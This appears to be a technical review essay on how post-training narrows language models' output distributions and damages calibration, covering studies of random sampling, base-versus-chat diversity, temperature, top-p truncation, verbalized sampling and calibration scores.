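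One study tested eight open models in both base and chat versions, and told the chat models to match their probabilities to the numbers in the text. Post-training shifted probability onto the permitted answers. In the marble task, the two colours together received 30–54% of the base models' probability and 54–100% of the chat models'. Post-training also concentrated more of that probability on one answer. Average entropy fell by 0.50 bits in the marble task, 0.36 bits in a set of short word problems and 1.19 bits when the model had to pick a number from a range.

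The correct distributions in the marble task had an average entropy of 0.81 bits, the same as a 75 to 25 split. The chat models' distributions had 47% of that entropy, which is about the same as a 93 to 7 split.

The favoured colour often depended little on how many marbles of each colour there were. GPT-4o-mini tended to choose the more numerous colour if the prompt named white first, and the first-named colour if white came second. In both the marble task and the word problems, a simple rule that always gives 70% to the more numerous option came closer to the correct probabilities than any of the chat models did.

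### Asking for a random draw

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), Jang, Kim and Lee stated a distribution in the prompt, told the model to draw one answer from it, and repeated the call 200 times at temperature 1. The explicit instruction removed most of the ambiguity of a prompt about marbles, where a reader who accepts Wagner and Abend's argument could say that a chat model is supposed to give its best guess and isn't clearly asked for anything else.

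In tests by Jang and colleagues, GPT-4o followed the instruction "always output 5" perfectly but failed on everything else. When the prompt asked for A 70% of the time and B 30%, it wrote A in all 200 calls. With the percentages swapped, it wrote B in all 200. When asked for an even split between 1 and 5 with nothing in between, it never wrote 2, 3 or 4, as instructed, but it never wrote 5 either. The swap shows that the stated percentages determine which single answer the model gives, just as they would if the prompt had asked for the most likely one.

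With no distribution to follow, only a request for a random value, the model had favourites:

| Request | Favourite | Share of 200 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Integer from 1 to 100 | 42 | 78% |
| Integer from 1 to 10 | 7 | 97% |
| Letter | G | 47% |
| Coin flip | heads | 85% |

Only 15 of the 100 integers appeared. When 42 was forbidden, 52% of calls returned 37, so the concentration does not depend on one famous number.

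These favourites also explain why having the model work through a sampling procedure didn't help. In one version, the model had to draw a number between 0 and 1 and then look up the matching answer. For the 70/30 target, any number below 0.7 means A. Every number GPT-4o wrote was between 0.23 and 0.65, so they all meant A.

Some of these distributions were far from the ones requested. For the 70/30 target, the log-odds between the top two answers were 14.75 nats, or about 2.5 million to 1. For the even split between 1 and 5 they were 9.21 nats, or 10,000 to 1, and for a three-way split they were only 3.75 nats. When the prompt specified no distribution, the gap between A and B was 6.5 nats, so asking for a 70/30 mixture made the model more one-sided.

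GPT-4o is now an old model, but Jang and colleagues repeated the tests on five others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose 47 in all 200 calls for an integer from 1 to 100. GPT-5.4's answers varied much more. Its most common answer, 73, came up in 11% of calls, and 59 of the 100 numbers appeared at least once. Its draws were still far from uniform, and it missed three of five stated distributions by a total-variation distance (TV) of more than 0.2. These two models differ so much that a figure from one chat model is weak evidence about another.

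### Base and chat versions of the same model

Jang and colleagues compared base and chat versions of three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to find out what post-training contributes. For each of five target distributions, they measured the total variation distance (TV) between the target and the model's 200 answers.

| | Base, mean TV | Chat, mean TV |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
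| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

Qwen scored 0.54 on these five targets, the same as a model that always gave one of the most likely answers. The base models were not good samplers either, and all three missed both non-uniform five-way targets. As an exception to the general pattern, Llama's chat version was closer than its base version to a 70/30 target, with a TV of 0.02 against 0.15.

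Supervised fine-tuning can be enough to narrow a chat model's outputs. Mistral's developers describe its post-training as supervised fine-tuning without RLHF, and its gap is larger than Llama's.

Part of the difference could come from the prompts, because the base models saw three worked examples before each question while the chat models saw only the question, in their usual chat template. Jang and colleagues addressed this in a separate experiment by giving every model the same prompt with worked examples. They made each model by subtracting the base model's weights from the tuned model's, multiplying the difference by a number α, and adding the result to the base weights. An α of 0 gives the base model, 1 gives the tuned model, and 1.25 changes the weights by a quarter more than the developers' tuning did.

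For Qwen, the mean TV rose steadily from 0.198 at α = 0 to 0.459 at α = 1 and 0.519 at α = 1.25. The tuned model had a TV of 0.540 with the chat template, so the weights account for roughly three-quarters of the original gap and the prompt format for the rest. For OLMo 2, the TV rose from 0.236 to 0.317 and then to 0.410 between the base model and the SFT version.

A control suggests that more training alone does not cause this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder starts from the same base model and adds trillions of tokens of pretraining without instruction data. Its mean TV was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's.

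OLMo 2 is also useful because its developers released a checkpoint after every training stage. The mean TV was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR. SFT and DPO added about the same amount, and RLVR added about a third as much. Each stage started from the result of the one before, so these increments don't measure the effect of DPO or RLVR alone.

TV measures error, though, and a model can be wrong without being narrow. A perfect sampler would give its most likely answer an average probability of 0.46 over these five targets. In the α experiment, the base version of OLMo 2 averaged 0.40 and the SFT version averaged 0.48, which is closer to 0.46, but the SFT version was further from the targets. At least some of the error that SFT added to OLMo 2 seems to come from favouring the wrong answers. In Qwen, the average probability of the most likely answer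 rose from 0.59 to 0.85, which is clearly collapse.

### A good description and a bad sample

GPT-4o could describe distributions that it failed to sample from. When Jang and colleagues asked for either a list of 20 draws or a table of probabilities in a single reply, the mean total variation distance (TV) fell from 0.52 to 0.03. The other five chat models could also produce accurate lists. The ability doesn't come from post-training, since the base Llama model also stayed within a TV of 0.2 on every target.

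The model seems to construct the lists, even though they look like samples. The 20 items came in almost the same order across ten independent calls. When the prompt asked for a list of one item, the collapse returned in full.

The same thing happened with opinions. Researchers sometimes use language models in place of survey respondents, giving the model a short personal profile and a question from a real survey. Jang and colleagues ran 100 combinations of profile and question 50 times each on GPT-4o. For 57 of them, the model gave the same answer every time. On a larger set of 100 questions, the pooled answers of 100 profiles had a mean TV of 0.46 from the American public's real answers. Asking the model once per question how the public would answer reduced the mean TV to 0.22.

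Across questions, the model's error in describing how people's answers are distributed was uncorrelated (0.008) with its error in matching that distribution when sampled. An accurate description of people's answers is therefore no evidence that the model's own answers are distributed the same way, which matters to anyone who hopes to learn a model's propensities by asking about them.

### Three ways to train Olmo 3

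In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the next generation of the same model family through its training, looking at whole replies instead of single choices. For each prompt in 15 tasks, from arithmetic to story writing, they generated 16 replies and converted each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Their main measure of diversity is the average distance between the embeddings of two replies to the same prompt.

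Olmo 3 has three lines of post-trained models. The Think models are trained to write out their reasoning, and their SFT data is 2.3 million reasoning examples generated by just two other models. The Instruct models answer directly, and their data comes from a wider range of sources. The RL-Zero models are trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO. The table shows how much diversity changes at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

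| | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think and Instruct lines end with similarly varied replies, but almost all of Think's loss of variety happens at SFT, while Instruct also loses a good deal at DPO. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, which is plausible, though the lines differ in other ways too. Instruct's SFT starts from the Think SFT model, so its 38-point loss is a 62-point fall during Think's SFT followed by a 24-point recovery during a second round of SFT on broader data.

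The RL-Zero results suggest that reinforcement learning is not what narrows outputs, but these models also improved less. They solved between 50% and 61% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, against 93% for the final Think model and 80% for the final Instruct model. Reinforcement learning can also have a different effect when it follows the other training stages. The last stage of Instruct training removed 37 points of the base model's diversity on GSM8K, compared with an average of 5 across all tasks.

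Karouzos and colleagues tested whether reasoning first makes the Think models' final answers more alike. They inserted an empty reasoning passage so that the models had to answer at once. Accuracy fell by 18 points on GSM8K and by 32 points on a set of geometry problems, but diversity hardly changed. The largest recovery they mention was in story writing, where the average distance rose by 0.046, after training had reduced it from 0.54 to 0.20. The narrowing is therefore in the weights and doesn't depend on the written reasoning.

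Some of the lost diversity was in wrong answers. A model that solves a problem in half of its attempts produces many different wrong answers, and a better model produces fewer. To separate out this effect, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among only the correct replies on six tasks with checkable answers. Diversity lost among correct replies accounted for 83% of the total loss on a test of following formatting instructions, between 57% and 64% in mathematics, 38% on one set of programming problems and less than 10% on another. So on some tasks most of the measured loss comes from the model making fewer errors, and a raw figure like 62% overstates how many acceptable replies have disappeared.

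### Models with too much variety

Skobelev and colleagues found that some chat models' outputs were more varied than people's. They compared the two using the ratio of a model's coincidence rate to people's, which is above 1 when the model has too little variety and below 1 when it has too much. The small chat models that mostly repeated themselves on surveys had ratios from 0.74 to 1.64 on programming problems. The comparison there was with solutions that people had submitted, and solutions coincided if they had a similar structure. Fine-tuning on the human solutions moved the ratios towards 1 from both sides.

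They explain the mixed results by splitting the ratio into parts. Let *p* be the target distribution and let *b* be the average error of the fitted model, so that *b* is positive for answers that it gives too often. If C(p) is the chance that two draws from the target coincide, the expected ratio is

1 + (variance + Σ b² + 2 Σ p·b) / C(p)

Here, variance means how much the model's probabilities would differ between repeated training runs. The variance and the squared errors can only raise the ratio. The last term is negative when the model gives too little probability to the target's common answers, and it can outweigh the others.

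Suppose people choose A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and a model assigns them probabilities of 60% and 40%. Two human answers match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and two model answers match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. The ratio of the model's match probability to the human one is 0.63, so the model is too varied. If people had split evenly, the same model would have had a ratio of 1.04 and would count as slightly collapsed.

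For a uniform target, the last term is always zero, because the errors add up to zero and *p* is the same everywhere. So a model that is supposed to choose uniformly cannot be too varied. Much of the popular evidence for mode collapse since Janus's post comes from requests for random integers and fair coin flips, which can only reveal too little variety. The over-varied results on programming problems do not contradict this evidence, because a model could be more varied than the target in those problems.

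### Why the studies blame different stages

Karouzos and colleagues list earlier work that attributed the collapse to SFT in reasoning tasks, to the reward stage in creative tasks, and to DPO in storytelling. Their own results and those of Jang and colleagues also differ on DPO, which contributes almost half of the increase in OLMo 2 and almost nothing in Olmo 3 Think. The findings could differ for several reasons even if none of the studies made a mistake.

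Training data probably matters most. SFT on examples from two similar models teaches a narrow style, and SFT on broader data can undo some of the narrowing, as in Olmo 3 Instruct. The effect of a stage also depends on how much diversity earlier stages have already removed. After SFT, Think had only 38% of its diversity left for DPO to reduce, while Instruct had 62%. Differences in the effect of DPO between the two lines therefore reflect their starting points as much as their methods.

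The choice of measure can reverse the result. In story writing, Karouzos and colleagues found that the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20 in the Think line, while a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Counting distinct phrases alone would suggest that post-training had made the stories more diverse. The result also depends on the baseline. Karouzos and colleagues compared each model with its base version, Jang and colleagues with a stated distribution or a survey, and Skobelev and colleagues with people's answers. A chat model could be narrower than its base version and still more varied than the people it is supposed to imitate.

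Tasks differ in how many good replies they allow. Karouzos and colleagues found that reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model kept 99% of the model's diversity when it rewarded following instructions, and 88% when it rewarded code that runs correctly. A test mostly of programming problems would therefore show a larger loss of diversity from this stage than a test of open-ended requests.

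Finally, Jang and colleagues sampled from the full distribution at temperature 1, while Karouzos and colleagues used temperature 0.6 and kept only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. If SFT raises the favourite of two tokens to 0.95 and DPO raises it to 0.999, DPO makes the rarer token 50 times rarer at temperature 1. Under the other settings, the rarer token never appears after SFT, so DPO seems to have no effect. This may be one reason why the later stages seem to narrow outputs so little in the Think line, although checking this would require a second run at temperature 1.

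SFT alone can cause a large part of the narrowing, so collapse is not specific to RLHF. Preference tuning usually narrows outputs further if the model still has variety to lose. The verifiable-reward stage had the smallest average effect in both OLMo generations, with large exceptions on particular tasks. None of the studies trained the same model with every combination of stages, so we can't tell how much of the narrowing each stage causes.

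### Choices and wordings

Only some of these results are about how often a model acts in a certain way. Jang and colleagues counted choices between fixed options at temperature 1, so their figures are actual frequencies of action. Lovering and colleagues read the probabilities of such choices without sampling. Skobelev and colleagues also used choices in their surveys, but not in their programming problems.

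The main results on Olmo 3 concern the variety of text, measured by the distance between embeddings, which doesn't separate differences in wording from differences in choice. A model can refuse a request in a hundred different phrasings, or agree in half of its runs and refuse in the other half in very similar words. Karouzos and colleagues come closer to measuring choices by checking whether pairs of replies contradict each other. On PRISM, a set of conversations about contested values, contradictions still outweighed agreements in the Think models' replies, although the replies had become much more alike in meaning. In the Instruct models' replies, contradictions no longer outweighed agreements. The researchers could not tell whether the Think models were expressing several points of view or were just incoherent.

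The paper's results on majority voting also concern the answers models choose. On GSM8K, taking the most common of 16 answers improved the base model's accuracy by 24 points and the final Think model's by 0.4. The Think model gained so little partly because it was already right 93% of the time on a single attempt, and partly because its 16 attempts agreed so often.

All these studies measured choices among numbers, letters, colours, survey answers or solutions to problems. None measured decisions such as whether to deceive a user or carry out a harmful request. Post-training targets many such decisions directly, so it may concentrate them more than it concentrates the choice of a random integer, and it may also change which option is most likely. If a base model refuses a request in half of its runs, a chat version with more concentrated outputs could refuse almost always or almost never.

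## Can a change of temperature undo the sharpening?

If post-training makes a distribution too narrow, the temperature setting looks like the obvious remedy, since widening distributions is what it is for and changing it requires no retraining. Whether it works depends on what post-training did to the logits. At temperature T, the sampling program gives token *i* the probability

p_T(i) = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

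The log-odds between any two tokens are (z_i − z_j)/T, because the softmax denominator cancels. Temperature therefore divides all of these log-odds by the same number. If there are only two tokens and one has a logit 2 nats higher, its probability is 0.88 at T = 1, 0.98 at T = 0.5 and 0.73 at T = 2. The weights are the same in all three cases, so how often a model produces a token depends on the sampler as well as the model.

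### When temperature reverses a tendency

Temperature changes how much more likely one token is than another, but never which of the two is more likely. It can, however, change which of two kinds of behaviour is more likely, because each kind can begin with several different tokens. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model can open a refusal with only one token, which has a probability of 0.40, and can open a compliant reply with any of ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.06. Compliance is then more likely, with a total probability of 0.60, but at temperature 0.5 the probability of refusal rises to about 0.82.

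| Temperature | Refuses | Complies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% | 79% |
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.7 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 18% |
| Greedy | 100% | 0% |

The refusal token leads each compliant token by 1.9 nats, and compliance is more likely at T = 1 only because its probability is summed over ten tokens. Lowering the temperature widens the refusal token's lead over each of them. The two behaviours are equally likely at a temperature of about 0.82, so two people who tested this model at 1 and at 0.7 would correctly reach opposite conclusions about whether it usually complies.

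The result also depends on where the wordings diverge. Suppose the ten compliant replies all start with the same token, which has a probability of 0.60, and differ only in the next one. At T = 1 the eleven replies have the same probabilities as before, but at T = 0.5 the model complies in 69% of runs, and under greedy decoding it always complies. The sampler applies the temperature at each token separately, so we can't work out how often a reply of more than one token appears at T = 0.5 from its probability at T = 1 alone.

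*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) measured a tendency that depends on temperature. The prompt asked for a random integer between 1 and 30 and told the model to reply with only the number. Qwen3-0.6B, a small chat model, obeyed with a probability of 21% at T = 1 and 15% at T = 0.7. Under greedy decoding it never obeyed, because its most likely opening was "Sure", at 41%.

### Did post-training only scale up the logits?

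Suppose post-training multiplied every logit by some number *k*. Sampling the chat model at T = *k* would then restore the base distribution exactly, for every prompt. The base and chat models would also always share their most likely token, because this scaling wouldn't change the order of the tokens.

Lovering and colleagues asked models to pick a number from a stated range, and found that the base and chat versions had the same favourite number in only 48% of cases. They read this as a sign that post-training often preserves the favourite. Two random picks from the same ranges would agree in about 23% of cases, so there is some continuity, but far less than the sharpening hypothesis requires. The test is a little unfair to that hypothesis, though. The base models' favourite had an average probability of only 28%, so it was often nearly tied with other numbers, and a small change in the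 logits could replace it. The chat models also received extra instructions that the base models didn't.

Ansari compared base and chat versions of 15 models on integers from 1 to 30, and calculated the probability of each integer instead of sampling. The favourite, or most probable integer, was the same in only three pairs. Some of the changes could still come from temperature scaling. If the vocabulary splits 17 into "1" and "7", scaling first boosts "1", the first digit of many of the numbers, and the favourite could move from 5 to 17 without any change in token order. But in six pairs the old and new favourites start with the same digit, and scaling could hardly reverse their order. In one of these pairs, Qwen3-1.7B, the base version gave 17 a probability of 0.18, more than any other number, while the chat version gave 0.993 to 15 and 0.0004 to 17.

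The numbers that chat models avoid show both sharpening and a new avoidance of round numbers. Base models returned the lowest and highest numbers of a range 0.3 to 0.6 times as often as the numbers in between, and chat models almost never return them. Scaling up the logits would have this effect, because it magnifies an existing avoidance. But base models barely avoided round numbers. For integers up to 100, the median base model gave multiples of 10 about 92% of the share they would have if all the integers were equally likely, and the median chat model gave them almost nothing. Other multiples of 5 went from slightly more than an even share to 16% of one. A higher temperature would weaken the chat models' avoidance of round numbers, but it couldn't restore the slight preference for these other multiples of 5.

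In theory, typicality bias comes closest to pure scaling. Among equally useful replies, it raises the reference probabilities to a power γ. Zhang and colleagues note that this behaves like a change of temperature. If γ is 3 and each reply is a single token, sampling at T = 3 undoes the sharpening exactly. This generally doesn't work for longer replies, because the sampler applies temperature to each token, while the power applies to the probability of the whole reply.

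### How much heat would it take?

When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a 70/30 draw between A and B, the log-probability of A was 14.75 nats higher than that of B. A 70/30 split is a gap of 0.85 nats, so the temperature would have to be 14.75/0.85, or about 17, to produce it.

At that temperature the model would almost always write an irrelevant token. Suppose the vocabulary contains 100,000 tokens besides A and B, each 30 nats below A. At T = 1 their combined probability is about one in a hundred million. At T = 17.4 each of them is 18% as likely as A, and the model writes A or B about once in 12,000 runs. A program could exclude everything except A and B before sampling, but someone would still have to know that 70/30 was the right answer to choose the temperature. The same temperature would turn the 6.5-nat gap that GPT-4o showed with no stated distribution into a 59/41 split, and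 no finite temperature would make that split exactly even.

Raising the temperature makes unlikely answers more likely, but on the most collapsed prompts they can stay too rare for users to notice. In the GPT-4o example, raising T from 1 to 2 makes B about 1,600 times as likely, but B still appears only once in 1,600 runs, up from once in 2.5 million. Someone who tries a few dozen runs will see no difference. For a gap of 2 nats, the same change in temperature has an effect that is easy to see. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an online essay, claims that preference training makes the temperature setting "useless" because the distribution is the same at all temperatures. That matches what users see on the most collapsed prompts, but it is wrong as a general rule.

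### What a higher temperature fails to bring back

In *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) studied whether raising a model's temperature makes it cover more of what it should be able to write. They measured precision, the share of a model's outputs that are plausible under a reference distribution such as human-written stories, and recall, the share of the reference distribution that the outputs cover.

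Their explanation starts from the fact that few tokens fit at any point in a text. They estimated that in a set of programming problems, 90% of the next-token probability falls on 0.03% of the vocabulary. Softmax gives every other token a little probability too. The same temperature applies at every position. Raising it helps where the model gives too little probability to good alternatives, but where the good tokens already have about the right probabilities, it mostly makes bad tokens more likely.

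Small chances of error at each token also add up over a long reply. If unacceptable tokens have a combined probability of 0.1% at each position, 82% of 200-token replies contain none. If a higher temperature raises that probability to 2%, fewer than 2% of replies contain none.

In a toy task where models wrote out multiplications, Verine and colleagues found that recall rose with temperature at first and then fell to zero. In story writing and difficult programming problems, recall barely rose before it fell. These experiments measured coverage of reference data or of working programs, so they don't directly measure how much of a base model's distribution a chat model could recover. But the same obstacle would apply, because raising the temperature boosts bad options along with good ones that training suppressed.

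Verine and colleagues conclude that a model has to learn coverage during training. With one of their alternative loss functions, a 1-billion-parameter model's recall on stories rose from 8.9 to 12.6, while its precision stayed at about 81.

### Temperature as a repair of confidence

Temperature scaling uses the same formula to calibrate a model's confidence. After training, a developer takes questions with known answers and finds the temperature at which the model's probabilities best predict which answers are correct. The developer then reports the rescaled probabilities as confidence, and the answers stay in the same order.

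For example, suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, always gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.98, and prefers the right answer 80% of the time. A probability of 0.98 corresponds to log-odds of 3.9 nats, and 0.80 corresponds to 1.4 nats, so the fitted temperature is about 2.8. Rescaling by this temperature lowers the probability of the preferred answer to 0.80, which matches how often the model is correct.

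The rescaled probability is no longer the rate at which the deployed model acts. If the product still samples at T = 1, the model writes its preferred answer in 98% of runs and the other in 2%. Reading the rescaled probabilities as propensities would put the rarer answer at 20%, ten times too high. The developer could make the rescaled probabilities match how often the model gives each answer by also sampling at T = 2.8, but the model's accuracy would fall from 79% to 68%. It makes more sense to keep both numbers, the rescaled one as confidence and the original as a frequency.

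### Cutting off the tail

Samplers often remove unlikely tokens as well. Top-k sampling keeps the *k* most likely tokens. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (Tan, Valvoda and colleagues, 2024) describes both as setting the probabilities of the excluded tokens to zero, then rescaling the others so that they add up to 1.

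This matters most for rare actions. If a model opens a harmful reply with a token that has a probability of 4%, and one safe token has the other 96%, sampling with p = 0.95 removes the harmful reply completely. But truncation can leave an even less probable action in place. Suppose another harmful reply requires two unlikely choices in a row, each with a probability of 10% against 90% for the alternative. Both choices survive, because 90% is short of the 95% cutoff, and the reply still appears in 1% of runs. A test that uses truncation can therefore miss an action that appears when someone else runs the same model without it.

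Rescaling can also change which of two replies is more common. Suppose a model starts its reply with X or Y equally often. After X, its two most likely next tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and after Y they have 0.4 and 0.1. The most likely reply starting with X has a probability of 0.25, against 0.20 for the one starting with Y. If the sampler keeps only the two most likely tokens at each step, these probabilities become 0.31 and 0.40, because it removes tokens with a total probability of 0.5 after Y but only 0.2 after X. Tan and colleagues proposed a version that avoids this by rescaling over whole texts, but found that the usual token-by-token method approximated it closely enough for their purposes.

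Truncation usually has a small average effect. In Ansari's data, top-p sampling with p = 0.95 at T = 1 increased the distance from a uniform distribution by a median of 0.035 and never by more than 0.082, so truncation doesn't explain why chat models favour a few numbers. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) used an entropy measure that works like a count of distinguishable continuations. For OLMo, an open model, the count was 297 with full sampling, 287 with top-p sampling and 219 with greedy decoding. The count for OLMo's training text was 339, so even the model's full distribution was narrower than its source.

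An average may not show what happens to a particular rare option. Ansari found that with Qwen3-0.6B at T = 0.7, all 30 integers were possible before truncation, but 5 remained afterwards on one computer and 11 on another. The computers used different number formats, and tiny rounding differences determined which integers fell inside the cutoff.

### Putting the distribution into words

Another approach is to change the prompt rather than the sampler. Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, in which the prompt asks for several replies, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each. They reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any prompt, which is one particular joke when the prompt asks for a joke, but a varied list when it asks for a distribution. A program can then draw from the list at random.

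In creative writing, this method made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking directly, and raised human ratings by 25.7%. It recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity, and more capable models benefited more. Long lists lowered quality, so the researchers usually asked for a few replies at a time and repeated the request.

These results are useful to anyone who wants varied stories, but they are weaker evidence for Zhang and colleagues' claim that the stated distribution approximates the one learned in pretraining. Recovering two-thirds of the diversity doesn't mean recovering two-thirds of the distribution, because two sets of jokes can be equally varied without having any jokes in common.

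Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, adapted rejection sampling, a standard statistical method, to the same problem. A program draws candidates from a distribution that is easy to sample from, and accepts or rejects each one so that the accepted ones follow the target distribution. To imitate a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, it can flip a fair coin, accept every head and accept 43% of the tails. About 71% of the flips are accepted, and 70% of those are heads. In *verbalized* rejection sampling, a program still flips the fair coin, but the language model reads a description of both distributions and the candidate, writes out its reasoning, and decides whether to accept.

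The experiment tested 101 target probabilities with 100 draws each. With Llama 3.1 70B, the average error across four ways of phrasing the target fell from about 20 percentage points to 6. Rephrasing alone also halved this model's error when the prompt stated the probabilities of both outcomes instead of only one. But the best phrasing differed between models, and longer written reasoning didn't reliably help.

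The method works because the fair coin supplies part of the randomness. The model accepts every head, so it only has to make a random decision about the tails. The method also makes errors smaller. If the model accepted 23% or 63% of the tails instead of 43%, an error of 20 points, the share of heads would be 81% or 61%, only about 10 points from the target.

### What does a stated distribution describe?

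A distribution that a model writes down could describe the world, the request or the model's own behaviour. If the prompt asks how the American public would answer a survey question, the reply is an estimate about the world that we can check against a survey. If the prompt gives a 70/30 split and the reply repeats it, the numbers come from the request and may not match the model's own choices, as happened with GPT-4o.

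Token probabilities can mix these sources too. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) told models how often a coin lands heads, then read the probability of "heads" for the next flip. Base models gave heads about 60–80%, mostly regardless of the stated rate. Chat models followed the stated rate more closely, especially when it was 0% or 100%, but still leaned towards heads. The base models' probabilities seem to reflect how people write about coins, while the chat models' probabilities also reflect the request. Example flips in the prompt had more influence than the stated rate, and for Llama 3.1 8B as few as three brought the probabilities much closer to the target.

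To describe the model's own behaviour, the stated probabilities would have to match how often each answer appears in separate runs of the original prompt. Verbalized sampling doesn't aim for this, and the two can differ widely. In an illustration by Zhang and colleagues, a model asked directly for a coffee joke five times told the same one each time, in which the coffee files a police report because it got mugged. When asked for five jokes with probabilities, the model left that joke out, giving 0.18 to a pun about "latte love" and smaller numbers to four others.

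## What does the loss of calibration say about propensities?

When people say that post-training spoils a model's probabilities, they usually mean that it spoils calibration, so that chat models give their answers more probability than their accuracy warrants. Whether those probabilities can still measure anything, including how the models tend to behave, depends on what the calibration scores compare.

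### Two scores

The most common score is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by their probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average probability and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Suppose a model answers ten questions, and we record the probability of each answer it chose.

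| Probability | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 0.55 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.5 · 0.15 + 0.5 · 0.05 = 0.10. On average the probabilities are ten percentage points off, too high in one bin and too low in the other.

The Brier score, here 0.21, is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Confident mistakes raise the score most, so the one wrong answer at 0.95 adds about as much as three wrong answers at 0.55.

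Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model can push its ECE towards zero by always giving its overall accuracy as its confidence. A model that gave 0.7 to all ten answers above would have an ECE of exactly 0, even though its confidence would be the same for the three wrong answers as for the seven right ones. Its Brier score would still be 0.21. The ECE also depends on how researchers draw the bins, so figures from different studies are hard to compare.

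### The first reports

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic's base models, with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters, on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. The prompt listed the options by letter, and the model had to choose one. In this format the largest models were well calibrated, and calibration improved with size. But replacing the last option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

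Kadavath and colleagues also ran a quick experiment on a version trained with RLHF. It looked very badly calibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three sets of questions. With two options, that temperature turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.86. They warned that more intensive training might damage calibration in ways that changing the temperature couldn't fix.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed the same contrast in two charts. Both plotted the probability of each answer option against how often it was correct, using part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The base model's probabilities generally matched its accuracy. Post-training "hurts calibration significantly", according to the caption for the post-trained model. The base and RLHF versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, so the loss of calibration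 probably didn't come from lost knowledge.

Developers have since mostly stopped publishing such charts. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Olmo 3, and found no calibration results in any.

### Six base and chat pairs

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares base and chat versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, in two sizes each. The chat models answered MMLU questions twice, once with the plain prompt given to the base models and once in their chat template. The table gives averages over the six models.

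| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, plain prompt | 68.1% | 0.062 | 0.153 |
| Chat, plain prompt | 71.8% | 0.193 | 0.217 |
| Chat, chat template | 72.9% | 0.220 | 0.232 |

The paper reports that post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and roughly tripled the ECE, from 0.062 to 0.193. The template added another 2.74 points to the ECE. Both versions were tested with the same plain prompt, so most of the total increase in ECE comes from the change in weights, and about a sixth comes from the template.

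The increase in ECE varied widely between models. From the base model to the chat model with its template, ECE rose from 0.057 to 0.109 for the larger Llama and from 0.062 to 0.421 for the smaller Gemma. The Gemma chat model was right on 58% of the questions, so it would have an ECE of 0.42 if it gave every answer it chose a probability of 1. Its probabilities were therefore about as overconfident as they could be at that accuracy.

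### The model's own answers

The same study found that a chat model's confidence in an answer depends on who seems to have given it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model a question and one of its four answer options, then asked whether that answer was correct. In one version the answer appeared in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, and in the other the user supplied it. They measured confidence by the probability of the word "true", a stated percentage, and a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high".

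On all three measures, confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, by averages of 15.8, 18.1 and 26.8 percentage points. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with differences of 7.6 to 22.2 points. Sycophancy would produce the opposite pattern, since a sycophantic model should be more confident in the user's answers.

Each option was presented in turn as the model's "own" answer, including the three wrong ones. Only one option can be right, so the four confidences should add up to 100%. They added up to between 135% and 243% when the user supplied the answers, depending on the measure, and to between 198% and 315% when the assistant did. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the models treat an answer in the assistant's turn as one they must have found likely, since otherwise they would have written something else. The prompts also differed slightly in wording, with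 "your answer" in one version of the percentage question and "the answer" in the other, so the position of the answer may not explain the whole difference.

A model's ratings of answers it is shown are poor evidence about what it would choose. If the model gives "true" a probability of 0.6 after a wrong answer, it would endorse that answer in 60% of runs where the answer is already in the conversation, but it might never have given that answer itself.

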